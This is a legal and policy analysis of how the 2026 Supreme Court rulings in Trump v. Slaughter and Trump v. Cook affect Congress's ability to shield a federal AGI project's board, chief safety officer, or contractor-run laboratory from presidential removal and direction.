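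Breyer was right about a President who faces a hostile commission. But in his second case the board members' protection does limit the President, and that case becomes more likely the longer a President has had to appoint commissioners. In the model corporation, a President who had filled four of the seven seats would have a friendly majority, and the chief safety officer's protection would be the last obstacle. The 2010 ruling would damage the design most in that situation.

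The Supreme Court struck down only the board members' protection from removal, so the SEC could dismiss them at will but the board kept all its powers. The challengers had won their constitutional argument but still had to obey the board. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals* notes that the Court left the rest of the Act in place even though it had no severability clause, a provision telling courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. Hans Bader, a lawyer who had worked for the challengers, criticised the Court for leaving so much of the Act standing.

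### Trump v. Slaughter

Two later cases concerned agencies with a single director. In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Court struck down the for-cause protection of the bureau's director. In Collins v. Yellen (2021), it did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The housing agency's defenders argued that it had less power than the consumer bureau, but the Court held that the validity of the protection did not depend on how much power an agency has. It left both agencies in place. In Seila Law, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's structure by putting a multimember commission in charge. At that point, a seven-member board like the model corporation's would have looked fairly safe.

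In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or malfeasance, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A district judge ordered that she be allowed to return to work, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because Humphrey's Executor had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being fired without cause. The Supreme Court suspended the order, agreed to hear the case, and ruled for the President on 29 June 2026.

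Roberts, writing for the majority, started from Article II, which vests the executive power in one person. The framers had seen state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and they chose a single President so that the public would know whom to blame for bad decisions. Other executive officers are the President's assistants and use his power. If they could use it against his wishes, he would no longer control it. Roberts concluded that the President must be able to remove them at will.

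Roberts found support in the First Congress. In 1789, when Congress was setting up the Department of Foreign Affairs, the House deleted a clause that said the President could remove the department's head and added wording that implied he already had that power. Roberts read this as a decision that the Constitution itself gives the President the power of removal, so Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit his power to grant pardons.

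The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. Roberts held that all of this is executive power, and that the Court had long ago abandoned the idea that such work was only "quasi" legislative or judicial. If anything was left of Humphrey's Executor, he wrote, "we overrule it." Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on that 1935 decision when it created agencies insulated from the President. Roberts replied that this was "precisely the problem", because officials free from the President tend to fall under the influence of Congress.

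Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions no removal power apart from impeachment, and that Congress and presidents had been creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887. She thought the elected branches should weigh accountability to the President against other values, including stability and impartiality. She also warned that at-will removal undermines the other safeguards in such statutes, because a President can cut long terms short and can defeat a requirement for members of both parties by firing everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members left, both Republicans.

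Sotomayor's argument about 1789 is more convincing than Roberts's. The House was debating whether the Senate had to consent to removals, and the wording it chose does not address whether Congress may limit the President's reasons for them. She quotes the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work Roberts cites, to support the view that the First Congress left this open. Roberts's argument about responsibility is stronger than his argument about 1789, and it applies to AGI with some force. If a protected board released a dangerous model, voters could not remove the board's members, and the President could truthfully say that he had no power to stop them.

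Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that no President could control them, and now a President can. Congress can delegate such powers by a simple majority, but a President would probably veto an attempt to take them back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants the Court to respond by limiting what Congress may delegate.

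The ruling also addresses how a President could remove members of the project's expert Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse left open. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest existing model for that Board, among the agencies that will probably lose their independence. A President could very likely dismiss the members of an AGI safety board who voted no, whatever their statute provided.

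### The chief safety officer's protection

Slaughter was a principal officer, and the majority did not rule on inferior ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), published three days after the decision, describes as unsettled whether Congress can still limit the removal of an inferior officer, as in Morrison, and whether the President can personally dismiss one appointed by a department head. Traditionally, only the department head could dismiss such an officer.

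Some law supports protecting the chief safety officer from being fired. The Court has not overruled *Morrison*, or an 1886 decision that let Congress protect a naval cadet-engineer from discharge. Gorsuch described the 2026 holding as one about principal officers. *Slaughter* also helps the officer in one respect. If the President can fire the directors at will, the officer has only one layer of protection, so the objection to two layers that succeeded in 2010 no longer applies.

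The chief safety officer would probably still lose. Before 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court had already narrowed the Morrison exception to inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". The officer has one main job, but a decision to stop the country's largest training run is hard to describe as anything but policy. Roberts also quoted James Madison's remark that even "the lowest officers" should depend on the President through a chain of command. At argument, the government's lawyer acknowledged that his reasoning extended to inferior officers.

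If the protection survived, it would give the officer some time. The President could replace any director who refused to fire the officer, but the new directors would still have to accuse the officer of something the statute lists as grounds for removal and defend the accusation in court. If the statute lets the board overrule the officer, they might instead approve the training run themselves and leave the officer in the job.

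### Statutes that say nothing about removal

Congress often gives officials a fixed term without mentioning removal. It did so for Amtrak's directors, and in 2003 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the President could remove them without cause. Ordinarily, whoever has the power to appoint an official can also remove them, a rule the Supreme Court repeated in 2010. On that view, a six-year term only limits how long a director may serve without reappointment.

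Some historians and lawyers think that, at the founding, a fixed term meant that the President could not end the appointment early. Sotomayor cites research suggesting that it once had this meaning. She also relies on Marbury v. Madison (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall treated a justice of the peace with a five-year term as safe from removal. Roberts answers that the case has no bearing on executive officers because a justice of the peace exercises judicial power.

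Custom used to protect some officials whose statutes had no removal clause. According to Gorsuch, members of the SEC and the Federal Election Commission were independent in practice until 2026, though neither agency has a formal removal clause. A new AGI corporation would have no such custom to protect its leaders, and courts now presume that the President can fire an agency head at will unless the statute provides otherwise. If Congress thought that the corporation might qualify for an exception to *Slaughter*, it would need to write an explicit for-cause removal clause into the statute.

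### Choosing the chief executive

If the chief executive is an inferior officer, the model corporation's board can appoint that person only if the board counts as the head of a department. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the SEC is a department because it is a freestanding part of the executive branch, and that its commissioners together, not just the chairman, are its head. The directors of a standalone AGI corporation could therefore appoint the chief executive. If Congress placed the corporation inside the Energy Department, the energy secretary would be the department head, and the board would lose that power.

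This works only if the directors were validly appointed themselves. In a separate opinion in the 2015 Amtrak case, Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that whoever heads an agency must be a principal officer, so every voting member of a board that heads one should be a principal officer too. Amtrak's president, who had a vote, did not qualify. The model corporation can avoid that problem for its chief executive by giving them no vote, but its two investor directors would still be helping to run a government department, and to appoint its officers, without the President's nomination or the Senate's consent.

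Alito also doubted that someone who had not taken an oath to support the Constitution could exercise government power. The Constitution requires officers of the United States to swear that oath and to receive a commission, the document by which the President confirms their appointment. The freight railroads had pointed out that Amtrak's directors did neither, and the government did not reply. No majority has adopted Alito's view, and the five presidential directors could easily meet both requirements. The investor directors could take the oath too, but the President would have to commission people he had not chosen, and the corporation would be admitting that they are officers.

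The chief safety officer's appointment raises a different problem. Whether the officer is an inferior or a principal officer depends on supervision. In 2010 the Court classed the audit board's members as inferior officers partly because the SEC had gained the power to fire them at will. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, had argued that they could not be inferior officers while they were still protected from being fired. So the more independence Congress gives the safety officer, the more the officer looks like a principal officer. The President would then have to appoint the officer with the Senate's consent, and could fire the officer at will.

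### What at-will removal does to the model corporation

The staggered terms would have slowed a President down considerably. With a presidential seat expiring every 14.4 months, a President can fill four in a single term only if the first expires within 4.8 months of the inauguration, which happens in one term out of three. The fourth then expires 43.2 months after the first, in the last five months of the term. Without early resignations, a one-term President would either never appoint a majority of the seven directors or do so just before leaving office.

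At-will removal makes all of this irrelevant, because the President could dismiss all five of his directors on the first day. Confirming their successors in the Senate would take time, but he may not need any. Suppose the board votes four to three against a training run, with two of the President's five directors and both investor directors opposed. If the President fires the two opponents he can remove, the vote becomes three to two in favour. The corporation can then start training the same day, unless the statute requires more than five directors for a quorum.

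The dismissed directors could sue, but the decision they were trying to influence would probably be made before the case ended. Slaughter waited about fifteen months for a final ruling, which went against her, and was out of office for most of that time. A director who won after a delay that long would still be too late to affect most training runs.

A court that struck down the directors' protection would almost certainly leave the rest of the statute alone. In 2010 the Supreme Court did this with the audit board's statute, because it found no sign that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members served at will. Roberts acknowledged that the Court could in theory have cut the board's powers instead, but he left such changes to Congress. In 2026 Sotomayor argued that if the FTC had acquired too much executive power since 1935, the Court could remove the newer powers and keep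 the commissioners' protection. The majority did not take up her proposal, and described severing the removal clause as its usual practice.

In that case, the model corporation would keep its data centres, trained models, budget and any authority over other labs. It would probably also keep its disclaimer of agency status, along with any resulting exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act and similar statutes. The President would then control an AGI lab that was harder to scrutinise than an ordinary department, so in that respect Congress would have done better to put the project in the Department of Energy.

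Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the statute that the corporation's main powers lapse if a court strikes down the directors' protection. That would be clear evidence of what Congress wanted, and it would give a President who valued the project a reason to avoid a court ruling on the protection. But a company that the corporation regulated could try to shut the project down by challenging the protection, much as Beckstead and Watts challenged the audit board. The powers would also remain in force if the President fired the directors and nobody sued, because no court would have ruled.

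Without such a clause, Congress would have to pass a new law to take the powers back, and Gorsuch's warning about vetoes applies here too. A bare majority could create the corporation on the understanding that no President would control it. If a President later gained control, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and undo it.

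## Could an AGI project qualify for an exception to the President's removal power?

An AGI project could probably qualify only if it did little besides research. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can still protect the leaders of a federal body from dismissal at will if the body either exercises no executive power or continues a tradition of independence dating from the country's early years. A corporation that only trained and studied its own models could reasonably argue that it meets the first condition. The Supreme Court has so far accepted only the Federal Reserve under the second, and an AGI project has no comparable history.

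### What counts as executive power

In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts did not define the limits of executive power, because he thought the FTC's powers to make rules, decide cases and sue fell well within them. Congress told the FTC to deal with "unfair or deceptive" practices and largely left it to decide what those words cover. A company may have to obey an FTC ruling, or pay penalties, before any court reviews the case. When the FTC sues on behalf of the United States, it chooses which remedies to seek. Its case against Amazon produced a $2.5 billion judgment in 2025.

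Officials can use all three powers on people without their consent. Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, also said more generally that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a congressional mandate "against private parties". That clearly covers a corporation that licenses other labs' training runs, but it does not obviously cover one that trains its own models without giving orders to anyone.

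But Roberts did not say that power over private parties is the only kind of executive power, and two older cases suggest that it isn't. The postmaster in *Myers* (1926) ran a delivery service and regulated almost no one, yet Slaughter's own lawyer accepted at argument that he had "purely executive functions". In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that the Comptroller General's job of calculating spending cuts under a deficit-reduction law was executive, even though the cuts bound the President and the departments rather than private companies.

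A short passage of the *Slaughter* opinion, Part III-B, leaves some room for exceptions. Five justices joined this part. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the rest of the opinion. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with "executive or even sovereign power attached". He cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. He also gave the Boy Scouts of America, Georgetown University and a society of florists as examples of bodies that have congressional charters but no such power.

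These examples help an AGI corporation less than they seem to. The President does not choose the people who run Georgetown or the Boy Scouts, and neither body would meet the conditions that made Amtrak part of the government. The examples show that a federal charter does not by itself confer executive power, but they give a court little guidance on a corporation that has a board appointed mostly by the President, billions in public money and a mission set by statute, but no authority over outsiders.

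Roberts explained what is left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. He wrote that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not fall under the removal rule, and cited a 1989 dissent in which Justice Scalia suggested that the Constitution might allow a "branchless" agency with no governmental power. He added that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. A research corporation would have to fit one of these narrow categories to be exempt.

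In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a federal position is an office under the Constitution only if it is continuing and carries delegated sovereign authority, which broadly means legal power to bind other people or the government itself. This view would help an AGI project's case, because directors who only managed research would have no such power over outsiders. However, they would still sign contracts and spend public money, which arguably binds the government. The advice also does not bind the courts.

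If the argument succeeded, the model corporation's directors would not be officers of the United States, which would also solve the problem with its investor seats. The chief safety officer would not be an officer of the United States either, so the *Slaughter* rule would not apply to that job.

### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve exercises substantial executive power by Roberts's criteria. Its Board of Governors writes rules for banks and can fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements. Yet on the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court held 5–4 that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause.

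The case began in August 2025, when President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. No President had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence. Less than half an hour after the director published the accusation, the President posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause. Cook sued, and a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

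In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts, joined by Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters, refused to suspend that order. He held that when Congress gives an official a fixed term and allows removal only for cause, the official must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being removed. The President had not met this requirement, because a social media post was not enough. Cook should have had some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, although a written exchange would have been enough. Roberts did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether the President could eventually fire her.

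Roberts also rejected the government's argument that courts cannot review the President's reasons. He did not fully define "cause", but he set a substantial threshold. A court should ask whether the alleged misconduct makes the governor unfit for the job or the President just wants a "more congenial" replacement. A court can keep the governor in office while the lawsuit continues.

These rules would help the model corporation's directors if their own protection were valid. A President who wanted to replace a director before a vote on a training run would have to make a serious accusation, explain the evidence and wait for a reply. A judge could then let the director keep voting until the case ended, whereas Slaughter spent most of her lawsuit out of office. But a judge would do this only for a director who seemed likely to win, which depends on whether the Constitution allows the protection.

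### Why the central bank is different

The government had not disputed that the governors' protection from removal was constitutional. Thomas disputed this in his dissent, and Roberts responded by citing the history of American central banking.

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. To restore confidence, it created the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States on similar lines. The government owned part of the bank, but directors accountable to the private stockholders ran it.

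Alexander Hamilton, then Treasury Secretary, considered this arrangement essential. He wanted the bank under "a *private* not a *public* Direction" so that it could resist the government's short-term temptations. He also worried that if people even suspected politicians of manipulating the bank, they would lose confidence in it, probably when the country most needed its credit.

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816. The President appointed and could remove five of its 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the other 20. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. After a series of financial panics, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, which put private regional banks under a public board.

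Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in this lineage. He accepted that it is more powerful than the early banks, but he saw no reason why a central bank should be "trapped in amber". It mattered more to him that the Federal Reserve still follows their principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. In a footnote he added that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". This suggests that Congress could not safely put an AGI project, or the power to license training runs, inside the Federal Reserve and expect the governors' protection from removal to cover it.

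Thomas replied that the early banks held no sovereign power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as their lender of last resort. Hamilton had defended the First Bank by saying that its rules would "only concern the disposition of its own property". The Board of Governors, by contrast, is a federal agency that writes regulations and bans individuals from working in banking. Thomas traced the Federal Reserve's design to European central banks, especially the German Reichsbank.

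Thomas has the stronger argument about powers. Roberts's only answer was that the early banks had acted as a "watchdog" over state banks and the economy. Although Thomas wants a stronger presidency, his account of the First Bank is useful to a research lab. If the bank had no executive power because it only managed its own property, a lab that only managed its own chips and models could argue that it has none either.

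The law professors Aditya Bamzai and Aaron Nielson had already described several of the Federal Reserve's powers as executive in *Article II and the Federal Reserve*, a 2024 article that Justice Sotomayor cites. Congress could try to resolve the conflict by dividing the Federal Reserve's work. It could keep monetary policy independent, because the Federal Reserve carries it out partly by trading government bonds, as any investor can. It could then give the powers that only a government has, such as fining banks for breaking its rules, to officials whom the President can dismiss. Roberts did not require such a split and upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing enforcement powers.

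Sotomayor voted to keep Cook in office, but in *Slaughter* she objected that the exception has no clear principle behind it. She asked why only monetary policy should be protected if the founders knew that some government work should be free from political interference. She also asked how closely a modern agency must resemble an early one, and what happens when Congress gives the modern one new functions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the *Slaughter* majority, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. She dissented in Cook's case partly because she thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional question.

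The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the general rule in *Slaughter*. It suggests that courts may look for founding-era parallels when other officials claim protection from removal.

### The search for an AGI precedent

The best historical argument for exempting an AGI project would borrow Hamilton's reasoning. A President facing an election or a war might want to release a model before anyone had shown it was safe. Foreign governments and investors might also distrust a lab they suspected of serving one politician. If the Court were willing to apply Hamilton's principle outside banking, an AGI project would be a natural candidate.

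However, Roberts drew that principle from particular institutions that did a particular job. An AGI project would need to point to an early body that developed weapons or did scientific research outside the President's control, and there is no good example. When Congress authorised national armories in 1794 to make muskets for the army, it had the President appoint their superintendents.

The closest early parallel to an independent safety inspector was probably the board that tested the Mint's coins each year. The Chief Justice of the day sat on it, and Sotomayor cited it as an early case of partial independence. Roberts replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire. He thought the President could have removed even the Chief Justice from the board.

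The early banks also differ from the model corporation in that private stockholders chose most or all of their directors, which kept the banks at a distance from the President. When the President did appoint directors, as at the Second Bank, he could remove them. Nothing in that history supports for-cause protection for five presidential appointees on a board of seven.

The Atomic Energy Commission is a better precedent. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's work and gave its five members the same protection from removal as FTC commissioners. But even its founding statute kept the weapons under presidential control. The commission needed the President's consent each year to produce bombs, and he could order it to deliver them to the armed forces.

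Civilian research also has a mixed record of independence from the President. In 1947 Congress passed a bill for a national science foundation whose part-time members would have controlled the choice of its director. President Harry Truman vetoed it, objecting that it gave private citizens too much power over public money and policy. When Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, it let the President appoint the director.

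These examples would probably not persuade the current Court anyway. When Sotomayor relied on the long history of protected commissions, Roberts answered that Congress does not make a practice constitutional by repeating it.

### The project's functions, one by one

Because so little history supports them, the model corporation's directors would have to argue that they exercise no executive power. The strength of that argument depends on what Congress asks the corporation to do.

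#### Training models

Private companies train models without any government authority. A public lab that trains models binds nobody outside it and has none of the three powers that Roberts relied on in *Slaughter*. In this respect it is more like a university with a large federal grant than like the FTC.

The government's best reply is that the directors would be carrying out a law Congress had passed to get AGI built. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 1940 when it held that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which builds dams and generates electricity under a statute, does mainly executive or administrative work. NASA also does research, and nobody doubts that it is an executive agency.

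Congress could not easily write a statute that avoids this reply. The directors would look like officials executing a law if it gave them detailed instructions, and like policymakers if it gave them broad discretion over a technology this dangerous. Training is still the function most likely to fall outside executive power, because it requires no authority that a private lab lacks, but a court could rule either way.

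#### Selling access

Selling access to a model is ordinary commerce. Customers choose to sign up, and the corporation's power over them comes from a contract. The First Bank dealt with its customers in a similar way.

However, the postmaster in *Myers* also provided a service to willing customers, and his job was executive. The corporation could answer that the postal service differs from an AI lab with commercial rivals, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to establish post offices and the law restricts private competition in carrying letters.

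The corporation would lose that advantage if it used access to its model to punish people. Withdrawing access would have much the same effect as revoking a licence if Congress told the corporation to cut off any company that broke export rules, or if the model became so superior that businesses could not compete without it. Ordinary sales are safer. If directors protected from removal can lawfully oversee training, they can probably oversee ordinary sales too.

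#### Allocating public computing power

Congress might give the corporation a large computing cluster and tell it to divide the computing time among universities, start-ups and federal agencies. The directors could argue that nobody has to apply and that private foundations make similar choices about grants.

The argument for an exception is weaker for allocation than for training. The corporation would be distributing a public benefit and interpreting Congress's criteria to decide who deserved it. The Comptroller General's case shows that applying a statute to public resources can be executive work even when it imposes nothing on private companies. A court would probably treat allocation as executive work too, unless the corporation was only choosing partners for its own research.

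If the corporation could order private labs to hand over their computing time, it would clearly not qualify for an exception, because it would be enforcing a mandate against private parties. It would also face the due process objection that defeated Amtrak's power over the freight railroads.

#### Testing and licensing private labs

An exception is more plausible for a team that tests models than for one that licenses them. If the team tests with the developers' consent and publishes what it finds, its powers are plausibly the "investigative and informative" kind mentioned in *Buckley*. That claim weakens if labs must submit their models, because the team can then impose obligations on them. Even a team without such power may not be protected, since Justice Sotomayor expects the Chemical Safety Board to lose its independence, although it investigates accidents and cannot fine anyone.

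Congress could strengthen the claim to an exception by creating a testing office to advise Congress directly. Roberts said that Congress may have independent agencies for its own functions, so the President might have no right to dismiss the head of such an office. But the office could only report a dangerous model, not order a lab to stop training one.

The law is also unsettled for officials in bodies linked to Congress, such as the Library of Congress, which includes the Copyright Office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices let Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, continue to serve while she challenges her removal, but stressed that they were not ruling on the merits.

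Licensing is executive power on any reading of *Slaughter*. A licensing body decides whether a private company may do something, usually under broad statutory standards, and can penalise a company that acts without permission. The FTC's defenders lost even though they relied on expertise, which weakens any argument that the directors' decisions are technical rather than political.

#### Supplying the military

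A company that sells aircraft to the Air Force does not exercise executive power, and its board can ordinarily turn down a contract. The model corporation could claim the same freedom when the Pentagon wants its models.

The President has a strong counterargument in Article II, which makes him commander in chief of the armed forces. His lawyers would argue that a system able to plan campaigns, design weapons and direct drones is a military asset, and that Congress cannot let directors he cannot fire withhold it from him. Even the *Slaughter* dissenters left room for this argument. Sotomayor wrote that the 1935 precedent would not stop the Supreme Court from stepping in if Congress prevented the President from doing his constitutional job in areas like war or foreign affairs.

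But the Constitution lets Congress raise armies and make rules for the armed forces, and Congress has long limited the dismissal of military officers. In peacetime, the President generally cannot dismiss a commissioned officer without a court-martial sentence. He can still relieve a general of command immediately, although the general keeps the rank. By analogy, Congress might be able to protect a director's position and salary, but not the director's power to keep a weapon from the President.

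The argument is strongest when the corporation already has a system that the armed forces need in a conflict, and much weaker while the corporation is still doing research and has no military contracts. Most advanced computing has military uses, so a court that treated every such use as a matter of command would put much of civilian science under the commander in chief.

#### Running cyber operations

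If the corporation's staff used its models to break into a foreign government's networks, they would be gathering intelligence or using force for the United States, which is clearly an exercise of executive power. A private person who did the same would usually be committing a crime, so the staff would need the government's authority to do it lawfully.

The directors' only real defence would be to stay out of operations. They could build the tools and let US Cyber Command, the military command responsible for such attacks, decide when to use them. The corporation would then be a military supplier, with the difficulties that brings. Looking for weaknesses in its own software, or in a company's software with that company's consent, would raise no such problem.

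### Keeping research separate

The exception that survives *Slaughter* is for an agency that exercises "no part" of the executive power. This wording suggests that a corporation devoted mostly to research would lose its directors' protection if it took on even one or two executive tasks. Thomas, in his dissent in the Supreme Court case about Cook, reads the removal rule as covering officials who exercise "any executive power". If the model corporation could license private training runs, the President could therefore probably fire its directors even over a decision about the corporation's own research.

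Separating the two jobs would be safer. A corporation could train and study models with no authority over anyone outside it, while ordinary departments licensed private labs, allocated public computing power and ran military operations.

This division would give the corporation's directors their best chance of keeping their jobs after refusing a training run. But the President would control all of those departments, and one of them could pay a private lab to do the run instead if Congress gave it enough money.

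## Would a federally funded research centre run by a contractor be out of the President's reach?

Most of the staff at a federally funded research centre (FFRDC) would be out of the President's reach, because they work for the contractor and the President cannot fire them. The project would still be within reach, because the President controls the agency that sponsors the centre, and that agency sets the centre's tasks and can replace the contractor.

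### The contracting rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation is the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. Its section *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires each centre's sponsor to be an executive agency, which monitors the centre and is responsible for its overall use. The centre does long-term research that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as effectively.

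A centre has closer access to the government than an ordinary contractor does, and can see sensitive data and other companies' proprietary data. In return, it must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. This independence is mainly from commercial interests. For example, a centre that advises the Air Force on satellites should not belong to a company that sells them.

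The duty of disclosure would help a President control an AGI project. If the contractor found that a model could carry out cyberattacks by itself, the contractor would have to tell the sponsor, even if it feared what the President would do with the model.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* requires the agency and the centre to put their relationship in writing. The agreement states the centre's mission, whether it may work for anyone else, and what happens to its assets if the relationship ends. The agreement lasts at most five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time.

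Before each renewal, the agency reviews whether it still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the centre has stayed efficient and objective. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Part 35* (2025) leaves the decision to renew to the head of the agency. If renewals come every five years, a President who serves one four-year term has an 80% chance of being in office for one. An agency that ends its sponsorship must give other agencies that use the centre a chance to take it over, but the President could tell them not to.

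A federal research centre is easier to create than a government corporation, which needs an act of Congress. The head of the sponsoring agency approves the new centre, publishes a notice at least 90 days before the contract and notifies the White House science office. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before they spend defence money on a new centre, but this rule does not cover the Energy Department. A President with enough money already appropriated could therefore start an AGI centre at the Energy Department without a new statute, and the next President could close it just as easily.

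The limits on competition would be awkward for an AGI lab. A centre may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It also may not bid against them for most federal contracts, and it may not manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorises it. If the centre used government data to build a frontier model, selling access to that model would probably break the first rule. The bidding ban does not cover the contractor's parent company, so an AI company could run the centre as a separate unit and keep selling its own models. But the company would have a conflict of interest, especially if the centre could see rival companies' secrets.

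### Los Alamos

The government owns the site, the buildings and most of the equipment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The Energy Department sponsors the laboratory through its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration. Triad National Security, formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research nonprofit Battelle, runs the laboratory under contract. Under a standard Energy Department clause, *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024), the contract to operate such a laboratory is also its sponsoring agreement.

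Triad chooses the laboratory's director, but the department must approve the choice. The department also controls the yearly work plan. Congress appropriates money for particular programmes, and the department issues work authorisations that set the laboratory's tasks and spending limits. The department scores Triad's performance each year, and part of the company's fee depends on the score. The laboratory can spend roughly 6% of its budget on research that its own scientists propose, but the department oversees that research too.

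The department can end the contract without accusing Triad of any failing if the contracting officer, the official who can sign and change the contract for the government, decides that this is in the government's interest. Usually, the department lets a contract run out and invites new bids. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, when a company it had formed with Bechtel and others took over. The department declined to keep that company on after a series of safety problems, including a drum of the laboratory's waste that burst underground in 2014. Triad replaced it in 2018, and most of the staff stayed on under the new employer.

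The government could easily take over an AGI centre set up this way. It would already own the data centres and trained models, and a new contractor could hire the same researchers.

### From the President to the laboratory

Suppose a laboratory like Los Alamos is building AGI, and its director thinks a training run the President wants is unsafe. The President orders the energy secretary to have the run carried out, and the secretary passes the order to the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration. The President can fire either official for refusing.

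The order then goes to the contracting officer, usually a career civil servant, who can object if the order is illegal or outside the contract. But the department can withdraw the officer's authority over the contract and give it to someone else. Whoever holds that authority next sends the laboratory a written instruction.

The contractor is the first party in this chain whom the President cannot simply fire. It can refuse an order that is illegal or outside the scope of its contract, but a training run would be well within the scope of a contract to build AGI. If the contractor disputes the order, the standard disputes clause requires it to keep working while it appeals.

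The contractor can more realistically delay by asking for clarification or more money, or by insisting on finishing its safety reviews, which can take months in nuclear work. An AGI contract could similarly require a safety case before each large training run, but the department could waive this requirement unless Congress had put it in a statute.

The director and the staff can also resign. If only the director left, the contractor would propose a successor, and the department could reject candidates until it got one who would start the run. A mass resignation would do more to stop the project, because few people know how to train frontier models.

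The company can leave too, usually when its contract ends. AT&T, which had run Sandia National Laboratories since 1949, chose not to renew its contract and left in 1993. Martin Marietta took over, and Sandia continued its weapons work.

The law gives the weapons laboratories one useful protection. Each year their directors must assess the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile. The energy and defense secretaries must pass these assessments to the President unaltered, and the President must forward them to Congress. A similar law for an AGI centre would let its director warn Congress about a dangerous model, but it would not stop the President from using the model.

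### Why the removal cases hardly matter here

The director of Los Alamos holds no federal post and so is not an officer of the United States. Triad, the contractor that runs the laboratory, is not part of the government under the Amtrak test either, since no special statute created it. *Slaughter* therefore gives the President no power to dismiss the laboratory's staff, but he has little need for that power because his appointees control the contract.

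This protects a safety officer's job more than the officer's decision. An officer who refuses to approve a training run might keep the job, and federal law forbids contractors from punishing staff who report a serious danger to public safety. But the department could tell the contractor to let someone else decide, or move the run to another of its 17 national laboratories, 16 of which are run by contractors. The department also decides who gets the security clearances needed for classified work, so it can keep people out of a project without ending their employment.

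Contractor status also limits what the centre can do. Federal policy bars agencies from giving contractors "inherently governmental" functions, which include making binding decisions on the government's behalf. A research centre could test private companies' models and advise an agency on whether to license them, but the agency would have to make the decision.

### The Genesis Mission

The national laboratories are already carrying out a President's AI programme under these contracts. Trump (2025), in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one secure platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many research tasks) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at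 least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the energy secretary carries out the programme and sets the department's priorities, while the President's science adviser provides general leadership. The Department of Energy announced that the secretary had put Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, in charge. The President can fire all three.

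The President did not have to replace a laboratory director for the Genesis Mission to go ahead. By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects, whose aim it describes as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026).

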